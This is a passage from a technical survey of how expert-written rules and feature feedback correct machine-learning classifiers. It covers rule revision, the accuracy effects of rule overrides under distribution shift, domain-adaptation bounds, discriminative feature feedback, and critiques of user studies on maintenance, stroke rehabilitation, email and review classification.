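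These five requirements together are too crude for the watch reviews. Under inclusion, the company can delete rule A or keep it, but cannot narrow it. If rule B must hold in full, the company must delete rule A and loses the correct prediction for "Battery life is unpredictable". Rule B would also eliminate almost every other single-word rule for the negative class. Rago and Martinez therefore propose weaker forms of inclusion that permit narrower versions of a rule.

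They also argue that the right revision depends on how far the company trusts the feedback. During development, a single developer's correction should take priority. In an evaluation by a group of experts, new and old knowledge should have similar standing. After deployment to many users, existing knowledge should take priority. For the watch rules, with review 11 already in the set as a known complaint, these priorities could lead to the following revisions:

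| Setting | Rule A applies to | Rule B applies to | Review 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | "unpredictable" without "perfect time" | "perfect time" | relabelled positive |
| Evaluation | "unpredictable", unless "perfect time" appears without "slow" | "perfect time" without "slow" | stays negative |
| Deployment | "unpredictable" | "perfect time" without "unpredictable" | stays negative |

Giving the newest rule priority changes review 11's label from correct to wrong. Giving the old rules priority keeps that label correct but leaves the satisfied customer's review 4 labeled negative. Only the revision in the evaluation row labels both reviews correctly, because of the word "slow", which doesn't come from the postulates. The smallest possible revision would exempt only the exact text of review 11 from rule B. It would preserve nearly everything in both rules but fail on the next complaint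 of the same kind, which is why a useful revision often has to change more.

Rago and Martinez also warn that accepting only part of a rule can introduce bias. For example, if an expert's rule concerns a whole population and the system adopts it only for one ethnic minority, the revision may be biased even though it satisfies the formal requirements.

Their paper is theoretical, with no experiments and no finished algorithm. The revisions change the description of the classifier but not the classifier itself, so the two can diverge as feedback accumulates. Rago and Martinez suggest monitoring the share of known cases under each rule for which the classifier's prediction matches the rule's class. A low share could be a sign that the developer should retrain the classifier.

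## When a rule still holds on new data

An expert writes a rule after seeing a few mistakes, and the program then applies it to thousands of cases that nobody has checked. Nikitin and Kaski motivate their method with the claim that rules can extend to new distributions, but only some do. Whether a rule raises accuracy on the target data depends only on the cases where it overrides the classifier.

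### Counting overrides

With two classes, an override means that the rule and the base classifier disagree, so exactly one of them is right. Let q be the share of overrides in which the rule is right. Each of these adds a correct prediction, each of the others removes one, and all remaining predictions stay as they were. The change in accuracy is therefore

P(override) · q − P(override) · (1 − q) = P(override) · (2q − 1)

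A rule raises accuracy only if q, the share of its overrides that are correct, exceeds one half. A rule that overrides 4% of predictions with q = 0.8 raises accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. A rule that overrides 20% with q = 0.4 lowers it by 4 points. On the ten watch reviews, the rule about "unpredictable" overrode three predictions, two of them correctly, so the formula gives 0.3 · 1/3 = 0.1, or one more correct prediction out of ten.

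A rule can have high precision and still fail this test, because precision also includes the cases where the rule and the classifier agree. Suppose a rule covers 100 cases and is right on 90, while the classifier is right on 95. They might disagree on 11 cases, with the rule right on 3 and the classifier on 8. The rule's precision is 90%, but q is only 27%, and following the rule loses five correct predictions. In general, if a rule covers a share c of the cases with precision p, and the classifier's accuracy on those cases is a, following the rule changes overall accuracy by c · (p − a). A useful rule can therefore become harmful when the company retrains the classifier and a rises above p.

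With three or more classes, the rule and the classifier can both be wrong about the same case. Overriding the classifier then improves accuracy if the rule is right in more of the overridden cases than the classifier is, even if the rule is right in fewer than half of them.

Checking a rule this way takes few labels. The program can count the overrides without labels, and the expert then labels a random sample of them. If the rule is right in 20 of 25 sampled overrides, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so even the low end of the range for q is above one half. The sample must come from the target data and exclude the cases that prompted the rule.

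### How precision changes

For an input x that the rule covers, let r(x) be the probability that the rule's class is the right one. The rule's precision on the target is the average of r(x) over the covered target inputs:

precision = E_T[ r(x) | x satisfies the clause ]

A covariate shift changes how often each input occurs but not r(x), the probability that the rule is right on input x. The rule's precision is the average of r(x) over the inputs it covers. If r(x) is 1 for all of them, precision stays at 1 after the shift. If r(x) varies, precision can end up anywhere between the lowest and highest values of r(x).

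In product reviews, for example, "unpredictable" may describe the product or something else, such as the weather. Assume for simplicity that a review containing the word is a complaint if the word describes the product and praise otherwise. The shares below are invented.

| Reviews containing "unpredictable" | Describe the product | Describe something else | Precision of "contains 'unpredictable'" | Precision of "calls the product unpredictable" |
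|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches | 75% | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Hiking boots | 30% | 70% | 30% | 100% |

The keyword rule fails on hiking boots even though the correct class of each review is unchanged. The narrower rule holds for both products, but a program that only looks for words can't check whether a review satisfies the rule's clause. Even a rule that is always right may stop being useful after a covariate shift, if few of the new cases satisfy its clause or the classifier already gets those cases right.

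A concept shift changes r(x) itself. While a lender refuses everyone under 25, the rule "if an applicant is under 25, then refuse" has a precision of 100%. The lender then lowers the minimum age to 21. If half of the applicants under 25 are at least 21 and meet all the other requirements, the rule's precision falls to 50%. A concept shift can also make a bad rule good. The rule "if an applicant is 23 and has no debts, then accept" was always wrong under the old policy but may be mostly right under the new one.

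Unlabelled applications don't reveal a policy change, but an expert who hears about the new policy can rewrite her rule before any labelled case exists. If nobody tells her, her rule goes out of date along with the classifier.

### A bound on target error

To limit how badly a whole classifier can do after a shift, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that holds for every classifier h in a chosen family H, such as all linear classifiers:

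ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the errors of h on the source and the target. The version for finite samples has another term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled cases grows.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways that matter to the classifiers in H. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and the largest gap between those two shares, over all pairs, is ½ d(S, T). A developer can estimate d(S, T) without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs.

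The last term is the joint error, the smallest total error that any single classifier in the family achieves on the two distributions:

λ = min over h in H of [ ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ]

Let h* be the classifier that achieves this minimum. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate differs from their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½ d. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

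This argument doesn't assume that the correct class for each input stays the same, so the bound also covers concept shift. But if λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both distributions, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that there is then no hope of finding a good target classifier by training only on the source. Estimating λ requires labels from the target.

The four clusters in Nikitin and Kaski's experiments show how much λ depends on the family of classifiers. The clusters form an XOR pattern, so a straight line can classify at most three of them correctly. The fourth makes up half of the source or half of the target, so λ is about 0.5 for linear classifiers. A decision tree of depth two can split at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 3. Each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in both directions, so each threshold is three standard deviations from the nearest centres, and the tree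 misclassifies only about 0.3% of points. For such trees, λ is about 0.005.

A richer form of rule reduced λ from 0.5 to 0.005 without any input from an expert. But a small λ means only that the family contains a good classifier. A tree trained on the source alone would split on x₁, ignore x₂ and misclassify nearly every target point. Choosing the right tree requires information about the target, which can come from labels or from an expert.

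The bound gives no useful guarantee in this example. The horizontal line x₂ = 3 separates source from target almost perfectly, so ½ d is close to 1 for both families. The bound on the target error is therefore about 1 for trees and 1.5 for lines, and no error rate can exceed 1.

Ben-David and colleagues also consider training on labels from both distributions. If target labels get a share w of the weight and source labels get the rest, the weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − w) · (½ d + λ). The further apart the distributions are, the more weight a company should give to its target labels, even when it has few of them.

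### Asking what distinguishes two cases

The bound assumes nothing about feedback. With Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018), the guarantee comes from the expert's answers instead. In their protocol, she never has to write a whole rule. Each round has three steps:

1. A new case arrives.
2. The program predicts a class and shows an earlier case of that class as its reason.
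3. If the prediction is wrong, the expert gives the right class and a feature that the new case has and the earlier case lacks.

For example, the program classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse. The expert answers that a seahorse is a fish and, unlike a horse, lives in water. Some mammals live in water too, so this feature doesn't separate all fish from all mammals. It only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses.

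The guarantee assumes that all cases fall into m groups, each with a single class, and that for any two groups with different classes, some feature is present in every member of one and absent from every member of the other. The program has no access to the groups. Any decision tree with m leaves satisfies this assumption, because the cases that reach each leaf form a group, and the question where two paths split separates their groups.

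The program keeps a list of rules, each tied to the case that prompted it. If a rule covers a new case and predicts the wrong class, the program adds a condition to the rule to exclude cases with the feature the expert named. If no rule covers the case, the program predicts the class of the first case it saw. If that prediction is wrong, it starts a new rule with the expert's feature as the only condition.

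On the four clusters, this procedure could start with a point from the source cluster at (0, 0), which would make class 1 the default.

| Mistake | New point near | Wrong prediction | Point shown as the reason | Expert's feature | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | x₁ > 3 | A: if x₁ > 3, then 0 |
| 2 | (6, 6) | 0 | (6, 0) | x₂ > 3 | A: if x₁ > 3 and x₂ ≤ 3, then 0 |
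| 3 | (0, 6) | 1 | (0, 0) | x₂ > 3 | B: if x₂ > 3, then 0 |
| 4 | (6, 6) | 0 | (0, 6) | x₁ > 3 | B: if x₂ > 3 and x₁ ≤ 3, then 0 |

After four mistakes, rules A and B classify both clusters of class 0 correctly, and the default handles class 1. Apart from the occasional stray point, the program makes no further errors on either distribution.

Dasgupta and colleagues proved that the program makes at most m² mistakes, where m is the number of groups. Each mistake adds exactly one condition to one rule, so it is enough to count the conditions. A rule always covers the whole group of the case that prompted it, because all its conditions hold throughout that group. No later member of the group can therefore start another rule, and there are at most m rules. Each condition added to an existing rule excludes the whole group of the misclassified case. There are only m − 1 other groups, so a rule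 has at most m conditions, including its first.

The limit on mistakes doesn't depend on how often each kind of case occurs or the order in which cases arrive. A company could run the program on film reviews for a year and then switch to watch reviews, and the limit would still cover both periods together, provided that m counts the groups in both. This is an unusually strong guarantee against covariate shift. But all the remaining mistakes might come in the week after the switch, and with 100 groups the limit is 10,000. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) proved in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* that no other algorithm can avoid this growth with the square of m.

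In practice, the program can make far fewer mistakes than the limit. Dasgupta and colleagues ran it on 101 animals in seven classes, with a frog as the first case. It made 14 mistakes before settling on a list of eight rules and a default class. The animals therefore formed at least nine groups, so the limit was 81 or more. The list had separate rules for land reptiles and aquatic ones. No person took part in this run. Each feature was chosen at random from those that distinguished the two animals, so the run provides no evidence on how well people answer such questions.

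### What the expert has to get right

The expert's feature must be correct for two whole groups, including members that neither she nor the program has seen. In the watch example, "contains 'perfect time'" distinguishes the satisfied review 4 from the complaint in review 1. Ripple-down rules accept this feature because they check it against only those two reviews. But review 11 is a complaint that also contains "perfect time". If it belongs to the same group as review 1, the feature breaks the assumption and the limit no longer applies.

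A NIPS reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018) objected that the method seems to shift the entire effort of producing the model to the user. This is largely true, since the user supplies every condition in the final list. But the program decides which question to ask and keeps the rules consistent with the user's earlier answers, and that work is a large part of what made expert systems hard to maintain.

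Some cases, such as the platypus, don't fit neatly into any group. Dasgupta and Sabato show that if the program puts each exception in its own group, a single exception can require as many additional groups as there are features. They instead allow up to k exceptions, in which the class or the feature may be wrong. Their algorithm adds a condition only after enough cases support it, and deletes rules that receive too many conflicting corrections.

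A simpler algorithm by Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, adds each condition at once and deletes a rule when its clause reaches m conditions. It makes at most

m(m − 1) + mk

mistakes. With ten groups and five exceptions, that is 140, compared with 915 for the 2020 algorithm if all five exceptions can involve the same feature. Each exception can still cost up to m mistakes, because a rule built on a wrong answer keeps failing until the program deletes it. Sabato also gives an algorithm whose error rate approaches the rate of exceptions, but only if all cases come from one fixed distribution, which rules out a shift.

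*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) studies the protocol without the assumption about groups. It includes an example of how much a feature can add to a label, in which each case is an infinite list of yes-or-no attributes and one unknown attribute determines the class. On the worst sequence of cases, a program that receives only labels makes a mistake every time. If the expert also gives features, the first answer names the attribute and the program makes no further mistakes.

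Unreliable answers reduce this advantage. Let d be the smallest number of mistakes that a program can guarantee with a flawless expert. Bar Oz and colleagues show that if up to k answers are wrong, a program can limit its total mistakes to (k + 1)d + k by restarting whenever it has made more than d mistakes. For some problems, no program can do much better, so each wrong answer can cause about d more mistakes. In the corresponding theory for labels, k wrong labels add about k mistakes plus a term that grows only with the square root of k.

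Restarting would also help after a concept shift, which otherwise breaks the guarantee because the same group now has a different class. If the lender changes its policy once, the program makes at most d mistakes before the change. It restarts when the total reaches d + 1 and makes at most d more under the new policy, for a total of at most 2d + 1, as long as the examples it started from keep their classes. The program discards all its old rules when it restarts, including those the new policy keeps, so an expert who knows which rules have changed could prevent many of these mistakes.

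### Differences that don't matter

An expert can also tell a program that a difference between two cases is irrelevant. This helps when a model fails on new data because it relied on something incidental. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs at the factory and crashes when its owner asks for a glass one.

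In this method, the owner demonstrates the task once. The program then edits the scene on a computer, changing as little as possible, until the robot's existing policy (the model that chooses its actions) would act as the owner did. If the policy would have worked with a ceramic mug in the same place, the owner sees this result and says whether the material should matter. If she says no, the program copies her demonstration with the mug in every other material and trains the policy on the copies.

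She says only that the right action stays the same when the material changes, without specifying the action, so one demonstration can count for many scenes. Her answer also depends on what she wants, since another owner might consider the glass object a cup and not want the robot to fetch it as a mug.

Peng and colleagues tested the questions on 20 people, only two of whom had worked with machine learning. Each person judged 12 failures in three simulated environments, the most complex of which was a robot arm with objects in 29 shapes and 81 colours. After seeing only the failure, people often couldn't identify its cause, and in a pilot study with five people, none did better than chance. Seeing the edited scene in which the robot succeeded made people significantly more accurate in all three environments. Simulated retraining based on their answers also needed fewer demonstrations.

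Part of this improvement is unsurprising, because the edited scene differs from the original in the thing people had to name. The paper calls the comparison between-subject but also describes showing the edited scene after people had given a first answer. If the same people answered twice, a second look may also have helped. A program, rather than the participants, gave perfect demonstrations, so the study leaves out an important part of the work that the method requires from users.

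The result for differences that did matter is more important for rule feedback. When the task was to go to the blue object, for instance, people correctly rejected a red one as a substitute 79% of the time. Acting on the other 21% of answers would have trained the robot to ignore a difference that the task depended on. The researchers had assigned these goals, and people might know their own preferences better.

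The method also needs a list of the features that may vary and a program that can edit them realistically. It treats a feature as irrelevant either for one value or for all of them, so a user can't say that blue and green are interchangeable but red is not. The same limit would cause errors with reviews. An expert who reads "This watch is unpredictable" and thinks of clocks and phones might reasonably say that the kind of product doesn't matter. If the program then made a copy of the review for every product on its list and labeled each one "negative", the classifier would also learn that an unpredictable film is a bad one.

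## What happened when people's rules were moved to new cases

An expert who corrects a classifier's mistake may write a rule that works for her own company or patient but fails for the next one. Several studies have measured how well such corrections work on new cases, using feedback from engineers, therapists, students and annotators of film reviews. The corrections often helped with the cases people were looking at, but the evidence that they helped with others is weaker than some of the papers suggest.

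### Faults in office computers

In *Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations*, Nikitin and Kaski use their weighted average of rules and classifier to warn maintenance engineers about failing laptops, desktops and servers. They designed the system for dozens of organisations with thousands of computers each, so it has to work on computers unlike those it was trained on.

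Every two hours, a program on each computer reports measurements such as processor load, memory use, installed drivers and software alarms. The classifier uses about 32 hours of these reports to predict whether the computer will log an unusually high number of errors and warnings in the next five days. The labels come from those logs, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

When an engineer found a wrong prediction, she explained in ordinary language how she would have judged the computer, and someone translated her explanation into code by hand. Typical rules counted recent alerts or compared a measurement, such as free disk space, with a threshold. A rule could also return a probability, such as 1 for a computer that needs immediate attention or 0.5 if there isn't enough information to tell.

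Nikitin and Kaski tested the rules on 21 days of data from 1,075 computers at one company. They held back a random 30% of the data for testing and repeated this ten times. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of later trouble that the system predicted.

| | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone (gradient boosting) | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
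| With 3 rules | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| With 5 rules | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| With 15 rules | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| With 20 rules | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

For every 100 cases of later trouble, the classifier alone finds 69 and raises about 10 false alarms. With 20 rules, it finds 77 and raises about 15. Lowering the classifier's alarm threshold could have a similar effect, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. However, when the system used 48 hours of reports to predict the next 48, 20 rules raised recall from 0.68 to 0.73 without lowering precision, so the rules probably added some information.

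In a simulation, rules raised F1 from 0.34 to 0.57, a much larger gain than in the test with real rules, but each simulated expert had seen about three quarters of the training data. Neither test involved a distribution shift. In the test with real rules, the held-back cases came from the same company and three weeks as the training data.

Nikitin and Kaski also checked live predictions with engineers and customers on nine days over three weeks (the caption of the results figure gives both nine days and eight). They checked three to 26 predictions a day. In most cases the engineers found a real problem and opened a ticket, and some of these problems had already bothered the user.

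Users at this company had made about six requests a day, and the system led to more than three tickets a day. The paper's claim that the system could reduce user complaints by up to 50% is based on these figures and assumes that each ticket prevents one request, which nobody measured. The live check also didn't include a version of the system without rules. Engineers had used the system for a year by the time of publication, so they presumably found it useful, but the rules may have contributed little to its usefulness.

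### Choosing rules for a new organisation

When a new organisation joins, the system has to decide which of the existing rules to use there. It can't try every combination, since even 20 rules have more than a million subsets. Nikitin and Kaski therefore start with rules from the organisations whose computers are most similar. They measure similarity by the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions P and Q:

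MMD(P, Q) = ‖ E_P[φ(X)] − E_Q[φ(Y)] ‖

The function φ turns the measurements into a list of features, and the formula compares the averages of those lists. Suppose every computer at one company has 50 GB of free disk space, while at another half have 10 GB and half have 90 GB. If φ(x) = x, both averages are 50 and the distance is 0. If φ(x) = (x, x²), the averages are (50, 2500) and (50, 4100), so the distance is 1,600. A φ with more features can detect more kinds of difference.

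The procedure then has three steps:

1. Rank the existing organisations by their distance from the new one.
2. Starting with the closest, add all the rules from one organisation at a time. Keep them if they improve predictions on the new organisation's historical data.
3. Go back to the organisations whose rules failed as a group, and test those rules one by one.

Unlike the ranking, the other two steps need labels, which the logs supply automatically but only after a delay. The first labelled case takes more than six days, because it requires 32 hours of reports and a five-day prediction period. The ranking only sets the order in which the program tries the rules. The program uses the labelled history to decide whether to keep each rule, which protects the new organisation from rules that suit similar computers but predict the wrong outcome there.

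The acceptance test printed in the paper doesn't match the text. According to the text, the program adds rules "if they increase predictive performance". The printed algorithm instead calculates

δ = | performance without the rules − performance with them |

and keeps the rules if δ is above 0. If a group of rules lowered F1 from 0.77 to 0.70, δ would be 0.07 and the program would keep them. This is probably a slip in the notation, because the paper also claims that adding rules this way never lowers performance. A developer who copies the algorithm should remove the absolute value and reverse the subtraction, so that δ is above 0 only when the rules raise performance.

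The program keeps any rule that raises the score, even by a small amount. Suppose ten organisations contribute 20 rules each, and none of the 200 is useful at the new organisation. Some will still raise the score slightly by chance, and the program will keep them. The promise that performance doesn't fall therefore applies only to the historical data used to choose the rules. A safer version would require a gain larger than the usual variation between test sets, or check the final selection on later data.

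Nikitin and Kaski's experiment shows that engineers' rules can help a little at the company that supplied the data. The appendix mentions good results at four companies, but the paper doesn't compare a new company's predictions with and without rules from elsewhere, so it is still unclear whether the rules help when moved to another company.

### Rules for one patient and for all patients

In *RuleEdit* (2026), Lee and Teo tested corrections both on the patient they were made for and more widely. Their 21 participants were nine therapists with experience of stroke rehabilitation and 12 novices, who were students or other health workers. The participants watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. Each video gets one of three grades for range of motion (whether the hand reaches its target) and one for compensation (whether the patient also lifts the shoulder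 or leans). A neural network predicted these grades with average F1 scores of 83% and 81% on patients who were not in its training data.

Each rule took one measurement from the video, such as the distance between wrist and head, and used two thresholds to turn it into a grade. A program had learned the thresholds from data, and the system used the three best rules. Participants could select rules and adjust their thresholds, but they didn't write rules from scratch.

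In the first phase, the rules served only as warnings. Participants graded 14 videos on their own. They then made 14 decisions with the network's prediction, and 14 with both the prediction and a table showing where the rules disagreed with it. In each set, the network was wrong about four of the 14 videos.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and rule table |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before seeing the prediction | 67.7% | 67.9% |
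| Accuracy afterwards | 69.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct predictions accepted | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 41.6% | 62.1% |
| Changed from a right grade to a wrong one | 12.7% | 4.7% |

When participants saw only the network's prediction, they did no better than the network, which was right 71% of the time. They clearly beat it when they also saw the rule table, and both therapists and novices improved. Showing people the rules is safer than letting the rules override the classifier automatically. If a rule is wrong, the therapist only has to look at the video again, and she can still give the right grade.

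The warnings may have been unusually good, though. The three rules alone scored about 0.91, well above the network. Lee and Teo had chosen them by their performance on held-out data, and the paper doesn't make clear whether those data included the patients that participants later graded. If they did, the rules had an advantage that they wouldn't have with new patients. The same doubt applies to the finding that disagreement between the rules and the network was a better sign of an error than the network's own confidence.

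In the second phase, participants corrected grades and edited rules, mostly for cases the network had got wrong. Under each of two conditions, they made six rule edits across three cases. In both, before a participant saved an edit, the system showed how much the edit was likely to change performance. In one, it also showed a map of patients before and after the edit, with similar patients close together.

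The network stayed the same. The system calculated the preview by averaging the network's probabilities with those of the rules, giving the network and each rule equal weight. With three rules, the network had only a quarter of the weight, compared with about 85% at the best setting in the 2021 study of product reviews. Edits could therefore change even confident predictions.

Lee and Teo then compared performance with the original network. A local update used feedback only for the patient it concerned, while a global update went beyond that patient. The changes, in percentage points, were:

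| Update | Participants | Performance preview only | With map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | All | +11.50 | +36.38 |
| Local | Therapists | +11.20 | +33.89 |
| Local | Novices | +11.92 | +38.88 |
| Global | All | +2.38 | −5.05 |
| Global | Therapists | +5.58 | −2.95 |
| Global | Novices | 0.00 | −6.46 |

The local gains are large partly because there was a lot to correct. Performance can't exceed 100%, so a gain of 36 points means the network had averaged less than 64% on these patients. It is also easier to write a rule that works for one patient. The dataset contains about 20 videos per stroke patient, and the same person probably moves in much the same way each time. If a participant moves a threshold past this patient's usual measurement, nearly all of the patient's videos get the same new grade. The new threshold may grade this patient correctly but be wrong for someone with a different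 build or injury.

The preview may also have used the same videos as the final score. Lee and Teo calculate the preview on a "held-out evaluation split" and the final result on a "held-out evaluation set", and they don't say whether the two differ. If they are the same, participants could watch their final score change as they adjusted their thresholds.

This wouldn't by itself explain the advantage of the map, because participants saw the projected performance in both conditions. But the program uses the edited grades to draw the map and tends to place patients with the same grade close together, so even a wrong edit can make the map look tidier. Novices also gained slightly more than therapists, which suggests that the local gains came mainly from adjusting rules to the display and less from clinical knowledge. However, moving a few thresholds gives therapists little chance to use what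 they know.

The results table also doesn't indicate which of two tests its global figures come from. The methods section describes one test that retrains the network on everyone's corrected grades and another that applies the rules edited for one patient to other patients. A separate analysis of retraining gives an overall change of −6.46, the same as the novices' figure with the map. This could be a coincidence, or the global figures could come from retraining on corrected grades, not from applying rules.

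Lee and Teo conclude that the rules had "limited cross-patient transfer", but they give no separate figure for it. The global results are a good reason to be careful about pooling corrections, but they don't show how poorly the edited rules transfer. In the retraining analysis, the network's performance on range of motion improved by at most 2 points, while its performance on compensation fell by at least 15. Lee and Teo think therapists have to assess compensation separately for each patient. If so, a correction for one patient could easily cause the network to make errors on another.

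### Improving the score on the screen

In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) kept the data that people saw separate from the data used for the final score. They recruited 25 people with some training in machine learning. Each person worked on a film-review classifier trained on 400 reviews, with about 6,460 words and phrases as features.

The program showed a person the 56 features that seemed most informative, one at a time. For each, it trained the model with and without the feature and showed both F1 scores on 100 development reviews, and the person decided whether to keep the feature. Average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development reviews but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 other film reviews. The fall was not statistically significant, so the edits probably made little real difference. The gain on the development reviews did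 not carry over to the other reviews, even though there was no distribution shift.

Much of the change people saw in the score was probably noise. Keeping or dropping a single feature changed the displayed score by four to five points on average, which is a lot for one feature out of thousands. With only 100 reviews, a few changed predictions are enough to move the score this much. The model was also a random forest, whose predictions can vary each time it is trained. Participants didn't follow the score closely. Their decisions agreed with it for about 30 of the 56 features, only slightly more than would be expected if they had ignored it.

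In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues gave 100 online workers the same kind of task with invented scores. The workers relied much more on how positive or negative a word was than on the score. This ought to protect them from noise in the scores, but the model may already have learned what they knew, since a classifier trained on 400 film reviews has had many chances to learn that "awful" is negative.

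Wu and colleagues also simulated several strategies for choosing features, with different datasets, learning algorithms and amounts of training data. None significantly improved performance on held-out data except in a few settings, such as when the model's complexity was extremely limited. In those settings, feedback made a bad model slightly better, but still worse than an ordinary one.

These experiments covered only whether a model should use a word, and a person who writes a rule can contribute more than that. But the risk also applies to rules, because experts who see a new score after every edit may be tempted to keep whatever raises it. On a small sample, many useless edits will raise the score by chance.

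### Keywords that moved the whole inbox

A year after the study in which students commented on printed emails, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues put such comments into a working classifier (*Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, 2008). The classifier started with 50 emails in five folders. Each of 43 students then had 40 minutes and up to 50 new emails. They could correct the folder, add or delete keywords, and increase a keyword's weight. 13 data files were lost.

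To use the keywords, the program looked at unlabelled emails and added up the weights of each folder's keywords that appeared in them. It then calculated

score = total for the best folder − total for the next best folder

and added the ten emails with the highest scores to the training data, labelled with their best folder.

Suppose a student gives "meeting" a weight of 2 for the Personal folder and "resume" a weight of 1 for the Resumes folder. An email that contains only "meeting" scores 2, while an email that contains only "resume", or both words, scores 1. The program therefore gives priority to emails that mention only a meeting and labels them all "Personal", although people write about meetings in every kind of email. Ten wrong labels have a large effect when there are at most about 100 others.

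On 1,051 other emails, keywords improved on a classifier trained only with the correct folders for 60% of the students. But the effect ranged from a loss of 46 percentage points to a gain of 54. Averaging the results that Stumpf and colleagues list for each student gives:

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct folders | 28.8% |
| Students' choice of folders | 28.2% |
| Students' choice of folders and keywords | 30.1% |

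Of the 18 students whose keywords helped, five gained less than one percentage point. The student whose keywords caused the largest loss had put 92% of the emails in the right folder, so labelling well did not guarantee choosing good keywords. This student commented that many keywords "could show up anywhere". Students who took longer between emails tended to get better classifiers.

The classifier trained only on correct folders also changed abruptly, so the keywords were not the only cause of the instability. When Stumpf and colleagues added a 51st example in one student's case, it misclassified nearly every email from a folder it had mostly got right. Its accuracy became steadier only after about 70 examples.

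The program highlighted every email whose predicted folder had changed. Twelve students complained about what the researchers call a "wall of red", in which one small change to a keyword changed the predicted folder for almost every email in the inbox. A rule that directly overrides the classifier can change predictions only for the emails it covers, whereas retraining the classifier on feedback can change any prediction.

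### Marked words in unfamiliar reviews

The clearest gains on data from a different source come from feature feedback. Katakkar and colleagues found that marking the evidence in a large set of film reviews could improve accuracy on product and restaurant reviews. The people who marked the reviews were not correcting a model, and they had no predictions or running score to adjust their marks to.

Even a simple linear classifier benefited. For each training review, the program made copies with some of the marked words removed, and trained the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copies. Accuracy on film reviews was 75.2% without the marks and 79.1% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. On Amazon and Yelp reviews, the classifier was hardly better than chance without the marks. With them, its accuracy rose from 50.9% to 68.7% on Amazon and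 from 55.7% to 74.8% on Yelp.

Katakkar and colleagues also checked whether words from the marked passages kept their association with the same class on new data:

| New data | Marked words that also occur there | Of these, words that keep their class |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 78.3% | 65.1% |
| Tweets | 30.9% | 60.3% |
| Amazon reviews | 45.6% | 47.6% |

On Amazon, fewer than half of the shared words kept their class, yet accuracy rose a lot. One reason may be that annotators marked whole phrases. In "worst film since Johnny English", the word "since" counts as marked although it expresses no opinion. A classifier can learn to ignore "since" and weigh the other words together, but an expert who turned each marked word into a rule would get many bad rules. The percentages also count each word once, no matter how often people use it.

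More marks didn't always help. With BERT, another pretrained language model, marks on a quarter of the training reviews raised accuracy on Amazon from 78.1% to 85.3%, while marks on all of them raised it only to 83.5%. On tweets, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 77.8% with a quarter of the marks and to 73.2% with all of them. Katakkar and colleagues suspect that the training settings happened to suit some amounts better than others, so the results aren't evidence that fewer marks are better.

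Results also depended on how the model used the marks. BERT was 86.8% accurate on Yelp without marks. Training it to predict the marks along with the class gave 85.7%, but making it select passages and classify the review from those alone gave 91.6%. The second method made ELECTRA worse at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Its F1 on sentence pairs from a different collection fell from 86.5% to 77.1%.

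### Why the results differ

The studies differ in who gave the feedback, what those people saw and how similar the test data were to the cases they worked on.

| Study | Feedback from | What they saw | Tested on | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikitin and Kaski | Maintenance engineers | Wrong predictions | Same company and period | Small gain |
| Lee and Teo, local | Therapists and novices | Errors and projected performance | Same patient | Large gain |
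| Lee and Teo, global | Therapists and novices | Errors and projected performance | Beyond that patient | Small gain or loss |
| Wu and colleagues | People trained in machine learning | Scores on 100 reviews | Other film reviews | No reliable change |
| Stumpf and colleagues | Students | Predictions and their keywords | Other emails | Large gains and losses |
| Katakkar and colleagues | Annotators | Film reviews only | Products, restaurants, tweets | Often a large gain |

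Expertise probably matters less than whether the feedback contains something the classifier hasn't already learned. Novices edited rules for stroke patients about as successfully as therapists, and training in machine learning didn't help people choose better words for a film-review model. The engineers could describe checks they had developed over years of repairing computers, while the people in the film-review study could mostly only confirm or remove words already in the model.

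A visible score may encourage people to fit their feedback to a small sample. The annotators had no score, and their marks did best on unfamiliar data, which fits this explanation. But they also marked far more material than the therapists edited, and they weren't reacting to errors. To separate these causes, researchers would have to ask similar experts to write rules with and without a running score, then test both sets of rules on data from somewhere else.

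The base classifier's accuracy on the new data seems as important as how different those data are from the original. Difference alone doesn't explain why some of the largest gains were on reviews of another kind of product. Following a rule helps only if the rule is right more often than the classifier on the cases it covers, and much the same is true of other corrections. The linear film-review classifier was near chance on Amazon reviews, so even imperfect marks could improve it. In the stroke study, the network averaged less than 64% on the patients for whom rules helped most, but over 80% across all patients. A correction good enough for the first group could easily make predictions worse for the rest.

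## Rules in plain language, applied by a language model

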